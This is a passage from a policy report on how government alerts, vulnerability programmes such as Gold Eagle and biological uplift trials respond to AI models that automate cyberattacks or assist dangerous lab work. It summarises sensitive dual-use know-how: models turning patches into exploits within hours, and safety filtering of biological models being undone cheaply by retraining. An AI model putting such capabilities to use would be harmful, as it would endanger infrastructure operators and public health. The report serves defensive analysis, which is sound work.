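CISA issued its own alert on frameworks, *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), dated 30 November. It reported numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and infrastructure operators. *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks* (Otto, 2026) reports that Switzerland, Italy and Germany published similar alerts. CISA named five frameworks but no model, and gave no indicators of its own. It recommended further reading from the FBI, Canada, Britain, Google and Microsoft, but not CAISSI's assessment of GLM-5.3, which had been public for ten weeks. Nothing in the alert suggests that CISA used American test results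 to decide what to tell defenders.

The FBI followed on 5 December with *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). The alert named ARTEX but no model. It also did not identify the culprits or the agencies they had attacked, according to *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026). It gave defenders traces to search for, including the word "artex" in the label that a program sends to a website it visits. The traces also included 102 internet addresses, according to *FBI says ARTEX shows a shift to 'largely automated cyberattacks'* (Constantin, 2026). The FBI advised checking these addresses before blocking them, because cloud companies may since have reassigned some to harmless customers.

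The FBI also advised organisations to let their systems automatically cut off compromised accounts and machines, and to have a person approve any payment or settings change requested by an AI tool that reads outside material such as emails. This advice should stay useful longer than the addresses, which attackers can easily replace.

ARTEX also shows how little a takedown may achieve. GitHub, its main source, stopped hosting it on 8 October. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control pages visible on the internet between June and late November, of which 7,596 (about 90%) first appeared after the takedown. Some belonged to researchers and legitimate testers, so this isn't a count of attackers. But the timing suggests that removing a model's weights from one site may not stop the model spreading.

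### From a test result to advice

The best example of turning a test result into advice came on 1 December, when UK AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved its Zero Energy range and the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the NCSC expected open models to reach a similar level during 2027. The NCSC told organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date, but that the result did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended network. It also gave defenders a list of jobs to do.

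The most demanding of those jobs was to patch internet-facing systems within hours rather than days. No organisation can do that for everything. According to The Record, the NCSC had already told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI uncovers old flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC described suppliers fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and Linux, which most servers run, receiving more than a thousand fixes in one month. An alert should therefore specify which systems to patch first, usually those a stranger can reach from the internet, because just telling defenders to "patch faster" is not much use.

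The deadline is easier to meet with fewer exposed systems. The NCSC suggested moving many of them behind a login service or a company's private network. If staff cannot scan, patch or monitor an old internet-facing system, they should plan to replace or remove it, and until then assume that someone may already have broken in.

For monitoring, an alert can describe how an automated attacker behaves even if nobody knows which model is behind it. CISA advises looking for sudden bursts of activity, disabled security tools and unusual outgoing traffic. The FBI adds quick variations on failed requests and accounts created within seconds. These signs come from the speed of the attack, so many should apply to different models. They may become less useful if attackers slow their tools to avoid notice, as the NCSC has warned.

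The speed of attacks also affects staffing. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, reports that Canadian officials have dealt with cases in which attackers gained privileged access to a target's cloud systems less than three hours after choosing it. An organisation whose only security engineer is asleep would miss the whole attack. CISA tells organisations to plan ahead by choosing who may cut off a system and testing the steps. Testing matters most for the automatic measures that the FBI recommends, since disconnecting the wrong machine at a hospital could delay treatment.

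### A worked case

Take a hypothetical open-weight model that can study a security patch, work out which flaw it fixes and build a working attack within six hours. Before the model came out, skilled attackers needed 14 days. An operator of a common remote-access product installs patches 21 days after release. All the figures here are assumptions. The exposed period for one flaw is

exposed period = max(0, P − A)

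where P is the time from the patch's release until the operator installs it, and A is the time from release until attackers have a working attack. The operator used to be exposed for 7 days. With the model available, it is exposed for 20 days and 18 hours.

Suppose also that an exposed operator has a 2% chance per day of a break-in, and that 400 operators use the product.

| Attack ready after | Operator's response | Exposed period | Chance of a break-in | Expected break-ins among 400 operators |
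|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Patches in 21 days | 7 days | 13% | 53 |
| 6 hours | Patches in 21 days | 20.75 days | 34% | 137 |
| 6 hours | Patches in 7 days | 6.75 days | 13% | 51 |
| 6 hours | Patches in 1 day | 18 hours | 1.5% | 6 |
| 6 hours | Disconnects within 4 hours, reconnects once patched | None | 0% | 0 |

An operator that patches in one week instead of three only gets back to the risk it faced before the model existed. It has to patch within a day to be much safer than it was then. Disconnecting the product reduces the risk even more, but staff cannot use it for remote access until the operator patches it.

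The 2% daily chance of a break-in is probably too low, because a cheap model lets attackers try more targets. At 5% per day, the slow operator's overall chance of a break-in rises to about 66%, while the chance for the operator that patches within a day is still only about 4%.

The slow operator is worse off if serious flaws keep appearing. If a new one affected its exposed products every 14 days and each went unpatched for nearly 21 days, it would always have at least one open flaw. An operator that patched within a day would have one open about 5% of the time.

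An alert about a particular patch could easily arrive too late. CISA would have to write it, and the operator would have to read it and act, all in less than six hours. If the supplier released the patch at 5 pm on a Friday, attackers could start at 11 pm. By the time staff returned at 8 am on Monday, the product would have been open to attack for 57 hours.

CISA should therefore send a general alert as soon as testers confirm what the model can do, without waiting for the next patch. The alert might read something like this:

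- **What has changed.** Government testers have confirmed that a public AI model can turn a security patch into a working attack in about six hours. There are no known attacks using it yet. Assume that attackers have it.
- **Who should act first.** Any organisation with remote-access products, firewalls or industrial controllers that strangers can reach from the internet.
- **Today.** List those systems. Disconnect any that you don't need. For each of the others, name a person who may switch it off without asking permission, and a deputy.
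- **When a patch comes out.** Install it within four hours, or disconnect the system until you can. This applies at weekends too.
- **If you cannot disconnect it.** Allow connections only from known addresses, and ask your supplier or contractor for help now.
- **What to watch for.** Bursts of failed requests, new accounts appearing within seconds, and security tools switching off.
- **What we don't know.** The test used one type of product and no human defenders. We will update this alert in two weeks, or sooner if we see attacks.

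The alert should link to the test report, which names the model, so that security companies can run the model and check whether their products detect it. A small utility could follow all the alert's instructions without opening the link.

### Who would miss the alert or could not act

The alert would miss operators that neither subscribe to CISA's emails nor belong to an ISAC. Some would be small towns that left the Multi-State ISAC when it began to charge. Others would depend on the contractor who looks after their computers to read the alert and act on it. An owner who has forgotten that a device is connected to the internet would probably ignore the alert even if it arrived.

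Some defenders would struggle to act on the alert. A water plant may be unable to switch off a controller without sending someone out to run the pumps by hand, and a hospital may have to wait for a device's manufacturer to approve a patch before installing it. Equipment that the manufacturer no longer supports may never get a patch. Meserole points out that skilled attackers may once have thought small operators not worth the effort, but that automation is likely to change this. Some of the operators least able to follow the alert would therefore face the largest increases in risk.

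The operators in the worked case may not be able to hire help quickly. Greig cites incident-response companies that had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wants technology companies to provide free tools, money and expertise to secure small businesses, water systems and local utilities. In *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, it also asks Congress to fund some of this work and proposes that CISA design a system for tracking breaches so that defenders can recognise similar attacks. Tracking would improve later alerts, but money for a contractor on call at weekends would probably help those operators more.

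### CISA's resources

The newest detailed account of CISA's staff, budget and leadership, from Axios, dates from May 2026.

| | Early 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | About 3,300 | About a third fewer by May, with plans to hire more than 300 |
| Budget | About $3 billion a year | White House proposal to cut as much as $707 million the next year |
| Director | Jen Easterly, until 20 January 2025 | Nick Andersen, acting; no nominee for the permanent post as of May |
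| Chief AI officer | In post | Vacant as of May |
| Regional offices | Ten | Current staffing unclear |

The proposed budget would also cut as many as 766 jobs, which Axios describes as another quarter of the staff. That figure presumably includes vacant posts, since 766 is about a third of the people who would have been left. Congress sets the budget, so the cuts are not final.

The regional offices are important for alerts because their advisers know local operators and can phone or visit them. By the end of May 2025, six of the ten regional heads had left or were about to leave. If each of the 400 operators in the worked case needed two hours of an adviser's time, ten advisers would take ten working days to reach them all, and fifty would take two. A staff shortage affects public alerts less, because a few people can write one for any number of readers.

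Former officials and industry sources told Axios that CISA was too weak to prepare operators for AI-enabled attacks. One source described it as "at the table, not in the game" during the response to Mythos. Michael Daniel, a White House cyber coordinator under President Obama, said the agency lacked the "bench strength" to explain to policymakers how the threat was changing and how industry was responding. Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, accused the administration of depriving the agency of staff, money and leadership.

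The administration has replied, mainly in budget documents and speeches since 2025, that CISA had strayed from its job. Officials say they are returning it to protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure, and ending work on misinformation that they regard as censorship. Trump's view of the agency is also partly personal. A source told Axios that he associates it with Chris Krebs, the former director who vouched for the security of the 2020 election. CISA did not respond to Axios.

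Some experts also doubt that CISA protected infrastructure very effectively before the cuts, so restoring staff numbers might not improve its warnings. But misinformation was only a small part of the agency's work, and the administration's argument does not explain why it left the chief AI officer's post empty or stopped paying for warnings to local governments. The administration's hiring plan suggests it now accepts some of the criticism.

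The timing of CISA's alert this autumn gives the critics some support. Microsoft published a report on ARTEX on 6 November, the FBI sent its first alert on the 13th and the NCSC issued its warning on the 24th. CISA's alert came last, on 30 November, although the agency had been responding to such attacks itself. It may have been helping victims privately before then, but a water company that relied on its public alerts would have heard about the frameworks more than three weeks after Microsoft's readers did.

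## Finding and patching the flaws a model can exploit

Operators can respond to a cyber warning by disconnecting and monitoring their systems. If the warning is about a model that can find software flaws, the people who maintain the software can also run the model and fix what it finds before an attacker exploits it. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office, notes that defenders can already use generative AI to detect flaws in source code. CSIS recommends using advanced models to look for flaws and having technical experts, often with the help of the same models, develop and deploy the patches. So far, finding flaws has been much easier than getting them fixed.

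### From a discovery to an installed patch

Most security researchers practise coordinated disclosure, in which they privately tell whoever can fix a flaw, and the public normally gets the details once there is a patch. Suppose a hospital's security contractor runs an open-weight model on the code of a remote-access product, and the output describes a flaw that would let a stranger log in without a password.

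1. The contractor records the product's exact version and the input that triggers the flaw.
2. Someone reproduces the flaw on a test machine. Models can write convincing reports of flaws that don't exist, so maintainers may ignore a report that comes without a demonstration.
3. The contractor tells the vendor. If the flaw is in an open-source library inside the product, the library's maintainer also needs to know, because other products may contain the same code. If nobody replies, the contractor can ask for help from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) through its online platform, VINCE. CERT/CC normally publishes after 45 days, even without a patch, to put some pressure on the vendor.
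4. The flaw gets a CVE number, short for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. Large vendors can issue these numbers themselves. The non-profit MITRE runs the programme with money from CISA.
5. The vendor writes a patch, checks that it doesn't break anything else, and releases it with an advisory.
6. If attackers start using the flaw, CISA may add it to its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. An entry needs a CVE number, evidence of real attacks and a clear remedy, so a flaw that a model has exploited only in a test doesn't qualify.
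7. The hospital installs the patch. Until then it is still vulnerable, whatever everyone else has done.

A flaw can be fixed very quickly when one organisation controls the whole system. Late on 25 February 2026, a researcher reported a flaw in an online portal run by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator. The regulator fixed it the next day and the researcher confirmed that the fix worked, according to OCC (2026). Nobody else had to install anything. A vendor with 5,000 hospital customers could write a patch just as quickly, but each hospital would remain vulnerable until the patch was installed there.

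### Where volume causes delay

The CVE programme published about 40,000 entries in 2024, before models became good at finding flaws. NIST, which adds severity scores and other details to the entries, was already falling behind that year. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said more than 99% of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched.

Practitioners quoted in *US Launches Gold Eagle to Coordinate AI-Driven Vulnerability Management* (Muncaster, 2026) mostly blame the delay on a shortage of people to do the repairs. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said that even before AI, every security team he had worked with had more repair work than it could finish. Vendors are also releasing patches in larger batches. Muncaster's magazine reported that Microsoft fixed a record 570 numbered flaws in its monthly release in July.

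Suppose a volunteer-run software project receives 40 reports a week. Of these, 24 describe real flaws, six of them dangerous. Checking a report takes an hour, fixing a flaw takes four, and the volunteers have 40 hours a week between them. Checking every report would leave them no time to fix anything. If someone else first removes the false and duplicate reports, they can fix ten flaws. Picking those ten at random would fix 2.5 of the dangerous flaws on average, while starting with the dangerous ones would fix all six. Even then, 14 flaws a week would go unfixed, leaving a backlog of 168 after 12 weeks.

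Attackers are exploiting flaws before the backlog clears. The security company Mandiant said in March that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days, according to Cybersecurity Dive. American Banker's *Cyber criminals are moving faster than banks or regulators* reports that in Verizon's latest annual study of breaches, unpatched software was attackers' most common way in for the first time in the study's 19 years.

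The KEV catalogue helps organisations choose what to fix first, but it had more than 1,600 entries by July, and Krell says federal agencies are missing their deadlines. The 2021 directive that set those deadlines did not penalise agencies for missing them, according to SecurityWeek. Under this June's directive, agencies must still put KEV flaws first, and must also give CISA their patching policies on request. When a model can turn a patch into an attack within hours, an operator that waits for a KEV entry may well patch too late.

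### Gold Eagle

Section 2(d) of EO 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse for software flaws. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, 12 days late. Under the order, the clearinghouse is meant to prevent duplicate scanning, find and validate flaws, prioritise repairs and help distribute patches. Companies take part voluntarily, and nobody in the programme can order a vendor to write a patch or an operator to install one.

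The Treasury leads Gold Eagle with CISA and the Pentagon. The launch statement (White House, 2026) also mentions open-source partners and critical infrastructure companies, but doesn't name them. Anthropic has said it will participate.

#### How it should work

Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE. Software then checks the reports, merges duplicates and ranks the rest, and CERT/CC decides which flaws to take up with the vendor or maintainer. A senior official told The Record (*Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*) that engineers from government and industry would also work on the fixes, and that Gold Eagle would use closed models such as Mythos to look for flaws. Open-source software is a priority because so much infrastructure depends on it and many of its maintainers are volunteers.

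CISA and the Treasury released the checking software in mid-August, according to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026). It is an addition to VINCE, and CISA told people with ordinary reports to keep using VINCE. The software should help more when a company runs a model over thousands of programs and sends in all the results at once.

#### Who runs it and who can see the flaws?

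When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In September, the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) described the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon as managing it together. A vendor whose report is lost would still not know which of the three to contact.

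Data protection is the more serious problem, because attackers would want to steal a large collection of unpatched flaws. Officials said in July that they were still building a way to report flaws to the right people without leaks. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security told Cybersecurity Dive that a central store would save attackers from having to break into more than a thousand separate companies and projects. Gold Eagle could reduce the danger by deleting technical details once the maintainer has them, though it would then have less information for spotting duplicates.

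Companies also worry about what officials might do with their reports. Pape (2026), in *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, cites a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting its flaws. A clearinghouse most needs to handle reports of flaws that have no fix yet, but Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, says in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that unclear protections could discourage such reports.

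Gold Eagle relies on the 2015 information-sharing act for this protection. Congress extended the act past September, but only until 11 December. Banks, utilities and other industries want lawmakers to extend it to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta (2026), *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that a long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026)). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues that Gold Eagle needs similar protections of its own and clear authority to share information about AI-related flaws (FDD (2026)). Until Congress provides them, a company would be wise to get confidentiality terms in writing before it joins.

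#### Is it worth having?

The government appears not to have published how many flaws Gold Eagle has validated or got fixed. Moussouris had urged officials to set a baseline so that people could judge the results. Without one, the White House's talk of unprecedented speed and scale is hard to assess.

Several experts doubted the idea from the beginning. Alex Stamos, security chief at Corridor, told Cybersecurity Dive that the private sector was already doing the job well and that the government should restaff CISA instead. The Linux Foundation has a similar programme called Akrites, the security company Chainguard has Athena, and IBM and Red Hat have Lightwell. Moussouris thought that researchers did not trust the Treasury the way they trust CERT/CC, but that CERT/CC had too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait for weeks or months.

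Better sorting of reports would still not provide more people to fix the flaws. Krell warned that Gold Eagle "risks optimizing the wrong bottleneck", since it would add more discoveries to a queue that was already too long. Opinions differ on how much sorting maintainers still need. Dan Lorenc, Chainguard's chief executive, said that organisations had become much better at separating real flaws from AI-generated nonsense, so validation mattered less than before.

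The best argument for Gold Eagle is that it could set priorities. The government often knows which industries criminals and foreign spies are targeting, which a volunteer maintainer can't know, and it can find out where operators use a piece of software. If one flaw affects an obscure website and another affects the controllers in 300 water plants, a maintainer with time to fix only one needs to know that. Lorenc thought telling people about a flaw and how to respond to it was a really important role for government. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, expected small operators such as local governments to benefit most, because they lack the staff to find flaws themselves.

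This would be valuable even if Gold Eagle handled only a few hundred flaws a year. In the volunteer project above, ranking the reports more than doubled the number of dangerous flaws fixed, without extra work by the volunteers. But CERT/CC needs enough analysts to do the ranking. Gold Eagle will also fall short if officials try to use it for every flaw that models find.

### Early access to closed models

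Defenders do best when they get a powerful model before attackers do. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, had this aim. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. A participant can scan its own code, tell other maintainers about flaws in theirs, and start installing patches while most attackers are still using weaker tools.

The head start lasts until attackers get a comparable model, which has recently taken four to seven months with open-weight models. A large software company can fix many of its own flaws in that time, but this helps its customers less if half of them take a year to install the patches. Early access also doesn't help protect software that no participant maintains or thinks to scan.

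EO 14409 would make early access a regular practice for "trusted partners". But the government can have a covered frontier model to itself for up to 30 days, and partners cannot use it to look for flaws during that period. Rival developers are catching up in the meantime, so officials should keep the period short if the results already look serious.

The choice of partners decides whose software gets fixed first. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to consult the heads of the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on an organisation's function. Read sensibly, those criteria could let the maintainer of a small library used in thousands of hospitals qualify ahead of a famous company whose software matters less. Publishing them would also make favouritism easier to notice. A secretive company might still get in by exaggerating the importance of its work, so someone would have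 to check the applications.

The Federation would like research centres to check the government's assessments of models. One of them is Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC and VINCE. The institute has the right expertise, but giving it another job without more staff could slow its handling of flaws.

Developers can also arrange early access to a model before they publish its weights, as Z.AI did for about two weeks with GLM-5.3. Two weeks is long enough to find a lot of flaws, but many organisations take longer than that just to install a patch.

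### When attackers have the same model

Once the weights are public, no one can reserve the model for defenders. An attacker can start scanning a popular program for flaws on the same day as its maintainer. The maintainer has to fix every dangerous flaw, because an attacker needs only one, and then persuade users to update.

Defenders still have the important advantage of not needing anyone's permission to use the model. A water company's contractor in Kenya can download it as easily as a bank in New York, if the contractor can afford the hardware. Defenders can run it on confidential code without sending the code to another company. No government can switch it off while they are working, as happened to Mythos users in June. They can also train their copy on the programming language or equipment they use.

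Maintainers usually know their code better than attackers do, and for commercial software they may be the only ones with the source code. They can also scan a new version with the model and fix the flaws it finds before release, so attackers never see them. This doesn't protect customers who still run older versions.

One scan is rarely enough. Suppose a program has 50 flaws that the model can find, and each complete pass over the code has a 20% chance of finding any particular one. If the passes are independent, the share that the maintainer still hasn't found after n passes is

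(1 − 0.2)^n

After ten passes, the maintainer would expect to have missed about 11% of the flaws, or five, and an attacker who also makes ten passes will probably find most of them. After 30 passes, the maintainer would expect to have missed almost none. Real flaws vary in difficulty, so later passes help less than the formula suggests. Still, a maintainer with the resources for 30 passes shouldn't stop at ten, and should try a second model if possible, since attackers can choose from several.

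Maintainers can use a capability warning to decide which model to run and which software to check with it. If CAISI finds that a new open-weight model is unusually good at attacking web browsers, browser makers can download it the same day and look for flaws in their own code. The public report should include the settings and agent software that produced the best results, so that each maintainer doesn't have to work them out again, unless publishing them would help attackers much more than maintainers.

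### The European reporting duty

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most hardware and software products that connect to other devices or networks. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027, but the reporting duty also covers products that were on the European market before that date. This matters because many of the products at risk are old.

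A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must send a final report within 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available. The reports go through ENISA's platform to a national CSIRT, which normally shares them with its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

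A manufacturer must report a flaw within 24 hours of learning that criminals have used it against even one customer. A laboratory finding alone does not trigger this duty. The rule therefore adds little when a capability warning first arrives, but it should help officials learn when attackers have begun to exploit the flaws a model can find.

It also creates a second store of information about flaws that may have no patch. While the EU was negotiating the law in 2023, dozens of security experts objected that governments could misuse such reports or lose them to hackers. The final version lets a CSIRT delay passing on a report for security reasons. The platform still needs the same protection as VINCE, and manufacturers should include no more technical detail than the rules require.

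### Who pays for the fixes?

Gold Eagle does not appear to provide new money for repairs, since the White House says it uses existing federal resources. EO 14409 told the budget office to look for grant money, but only for applicants developing advanced ways of using AI to detect flaws. It has no similar provision for the maintainers who have to fix those flaws.

Companies sell products that contain open-source code without paying the people who maintain it, so volunteers often do this work unpaid. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it pledged $4 million to open-source security groups and up to $100 million in credits for using the model. Large technology companies also back Akrites and Athena. These programmes are welcome, but their sponsors will care most about the software they use themselves.

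The companies that build a library into their products are probably best placed to pay for finding and fixing its flaws, since they profit from it and already employ programmers. The Cyber Resilience Act will push them in this direction by requiring manufacturers, from December 2027, to tell the maintainer about any flaw they find in an open-source component and to share the code for any fix they write. Someone still has to review that code, and governments could pay for reviews where no company has enough reason to, as Germany has done for some widely used open-source projects since 2022.

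When nobody can patch a piece of equipment, its owner usually has to protect it. Since 2023, a US law has required makers of new medical devices to plan for security patches, but it does little for older machines. The owner can put the device on a separate network, or install a filter in front of it that blocks the commands an attacker would use. Both cost much less than replacing the device, though staff have to maintain the filter and check that nobody has reconnected the device to the internet.

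Some states offer help. In August, California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to help find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks, in both critical infrastructure and the state's own systems. Elsewhere, a small water company may have to raise its customers' bills to pay for a new controller. If it can afford to replace only one of its six controllers this year, it needs someone to tell it which of them a public model can break into.

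## Biological warnings: who can test them and who can act

A software maintainer can fix a flaw and send the fix to everyone who uses the program. A warning that a model could help someone make a biological weapon usually identifies nothing that can be fixed this way, and it may not even specify a disease to develop a vaccine against.

The closest thing to a patch is an update to the software that DNA synthesis companies use to check orders. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) tested four screening programs whose makers had recently updated them to recognise dangerous proteins that AI had redesigned. Two reliably detected pieces as short as 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA), and the other two improved when upgraded. But Microsoft says that when its researchers privately told the makers of such software about the original weakness, the repairs took about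 ten months.

Biological warnings are also harder to test than cyber warnings. A computer can score an attack on a simulated network in hours, but checking whether a model's biological instructions work requires laboratory experiments, and no responsible tester would try them with a dangerous pathogen. The testers' notes could also help an attacker. The people who most need the result, such as DNA suppliers and public health officials, aren't on the lists CISA uses for its alerts.

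### From knowledge tests to written plans

The cheapest tests of a model's biological capabilities are sets of questions. For the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection gave Beam and 12 other open-weight models 100 questions on practical laboratory work with pathogens that worry biosecurity experts. A model got credit for a question only if it chose every correct statement and no wrong ones. All 13 models scored between 48.3% and 61%. According to SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, a score of 31% is higher than the median score of experts answering questions in their own field.

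Guessing cannot explain such results. On a similar virology test with four to ten statements per question, someone guessing would get at most about one question in 16 right. Beam scored 52% and the experts scored 21.1%.

Still, these scores would make a poor warning about Beam in particular. Beam came first on the pathogen test, but GLM-5.2 was only 0.3 points behind, and with 100 questions the margin of error is roughly ten points either way. Every other model in the comparison also beat the experts, so Beam added little to what people could already get. Reflection rated Beam's effect on the risk of biological weapons as "Limited".

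A harder kind of test is to write a complete plan. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes an experiment in which people without expertise wrote step-by-step laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high for those who used leading AI models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a ratio of odds, not of success rates, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the AI group would have.

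UK AISI scores protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks an essential component. It checked its scoring by confirming in a laboratory that selected protocols were feasible. It also found that models' troubleshooting advice was up to 90% better than human experts'. The models did less well at designing plasmids, the rings of DNA used in genetic engineering, and struggled to complete a design from start to finish.

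Computer-based tasks fall between written questions and laboratory work. The 57 novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues were about four times as accurate with models as without. Ten of them, from fields such as English and philosophy, did the written and multiple-choice tasks over two months. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding or agent task. The result is large enough to take seriously, but with so few participants, a few unusually able ones could have affected it.

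### The 2025 laboratory trial

The most informative public trial is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. It randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One, with 76 people, could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 people could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The developers' safety filters were switched off, which makes the trial more relevant to open-weight models.

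Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, with safety training but no scientific instructions, and had to figure out which materials they needed. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for the steps in building a virus. The main outcome was whether participants completed three core steps: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

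| Outcome | With models | Internet only | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core steps | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.759 |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% | 0.025 |

The main comparison is weak because so few people finished. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so models could have cut the chance of success by three quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers later pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further on average. More of them completed each step for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, and they succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

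Both groups said YouTube had helped them most. By the end, people with access to models found them less useful than they had in the second week, while those without access had become more convinced that they were missing out.

#### Were clumsy hands the problem?

Many people took the trial as evidence that biology depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain only by doing laboratory work. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found another reason participants failed. In the DNA task, the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 (21%) succeeded. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials and used them. Only 29 had used both the right materials and the right method in their last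 attempt, so the success rate for the lab work itself may have been as high as 41%.

The models had often given bad advice at a stage that needed no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues expect a new trial could find more uplift because, they say, models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better. That is reasonable, but someone who gets better advice could still end up with contaminated cells.

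### How long a result stays useful

A finding that a model gives no uplift goes out of date quickly. Active Site's trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its paper is dated 18 February 2026, nearly six months later. Open models trail closed ones by only a few months, so open-weight models of similar ability to those tested were probably available or close to release by the time of the paper.

A finding that a model provides real uplift stays relevant much longer if the weights are public, because people can keep using that model. The finding probably also applies to newer models that do better on the same tasks, but testers should check, since a newer model may be better at programming and no better at biology. A careful warning would therefore give the date of the trial and compare the models it tested with the newer model on the same questions.

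Outside testers can work quickly if they have tests ready. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says the organisation got access to OpenAI's model on 26 October, sent its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November. SecureBio found that an early version with the outer filters switched off rarely refused one dangerous type of request, and OpenAI supplied a corrected version before release. If the weights had already been public, SecureBio could have tested just as fast, but the correction would have come too late.

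### What CAISSI has published

CAISI's job includes biosecurity, but it has published much more about hacking. In late 2024, it and UK AISI included biology in joint tests of one Anthropic model and one OpenAI model, and its July 2026 summary on GLM-5.2 covered biological safeguards. It may have done more in private with the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which belongs to its TRAINS taskforce. It does not appear to have published a trial measuring how much any open-weight model helps a person with biological work.

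The nearest published example is DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the centre under a research agreement announced in February 2025. The government chose the subject, according to FedScoop. Experts selected questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and PhD-level reviewers checked them. Models answered about half the questions correctly, and the best model answered about 67% correctly.

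Scale expected models to refuse high-risk, low-benefit questions more often, but found no such pattern. Scale keeps the questions private.

Scale wants to know how much a novice gains from using a model, but the published scores are for models answering alone. The project also took 20 months from announcement to publication. CAISI could run a finished test on a new model within days, but it couldn't build one in time to respond to an urgent warning. If it wants a biological equivalent, it should start building it before such a warning arrives.

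### Models trained on biological data

General language models such as Beam answer questions in ordinary language. Specialised biological models learn mostly from data such as protein or DNA sequences, and may predict a protein's shape or how a mutation affects it. They are more useful to a trained scientist than to a beginner, who would not know what to ask or what to do with the output.

UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes biological models as typically open-weight and much smaller than leading language models. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* uses a broader dataset, in which only about 23% of models have open weights. Epoch AI found safeguards on 95% of leading language models but on 1.4% of the other biological models.

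The main safeguard for specialised models is filtering the training data. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, tested this by training protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters with and without data on viruses. Filtering made the models worse at tasks on viral proteins and left their other abilities almost unchanged, and the effect grew with model size.

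However, further training on the missing data restored the lost performance, using less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that filtering could also be undone in a 6.9-billion-parameter language model for under $100. This would require the right data and some skill, but the low cost weakens the case for relying on filtering when a developer publishes a powerful biological model.

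A warning about a specialised model should therefore go first to screening companies and to scientists who can judge what a skilled user might do with it. A warning about a general model concerns a much larger group of possible users, most of whom would fail to misuse it. A general model acting as an agent can also run specialised software. UK AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether agents can recreate a biological tool that its developer has kept private. If they can, keeping such tools private will give less protection than developers hope.

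### Who could act

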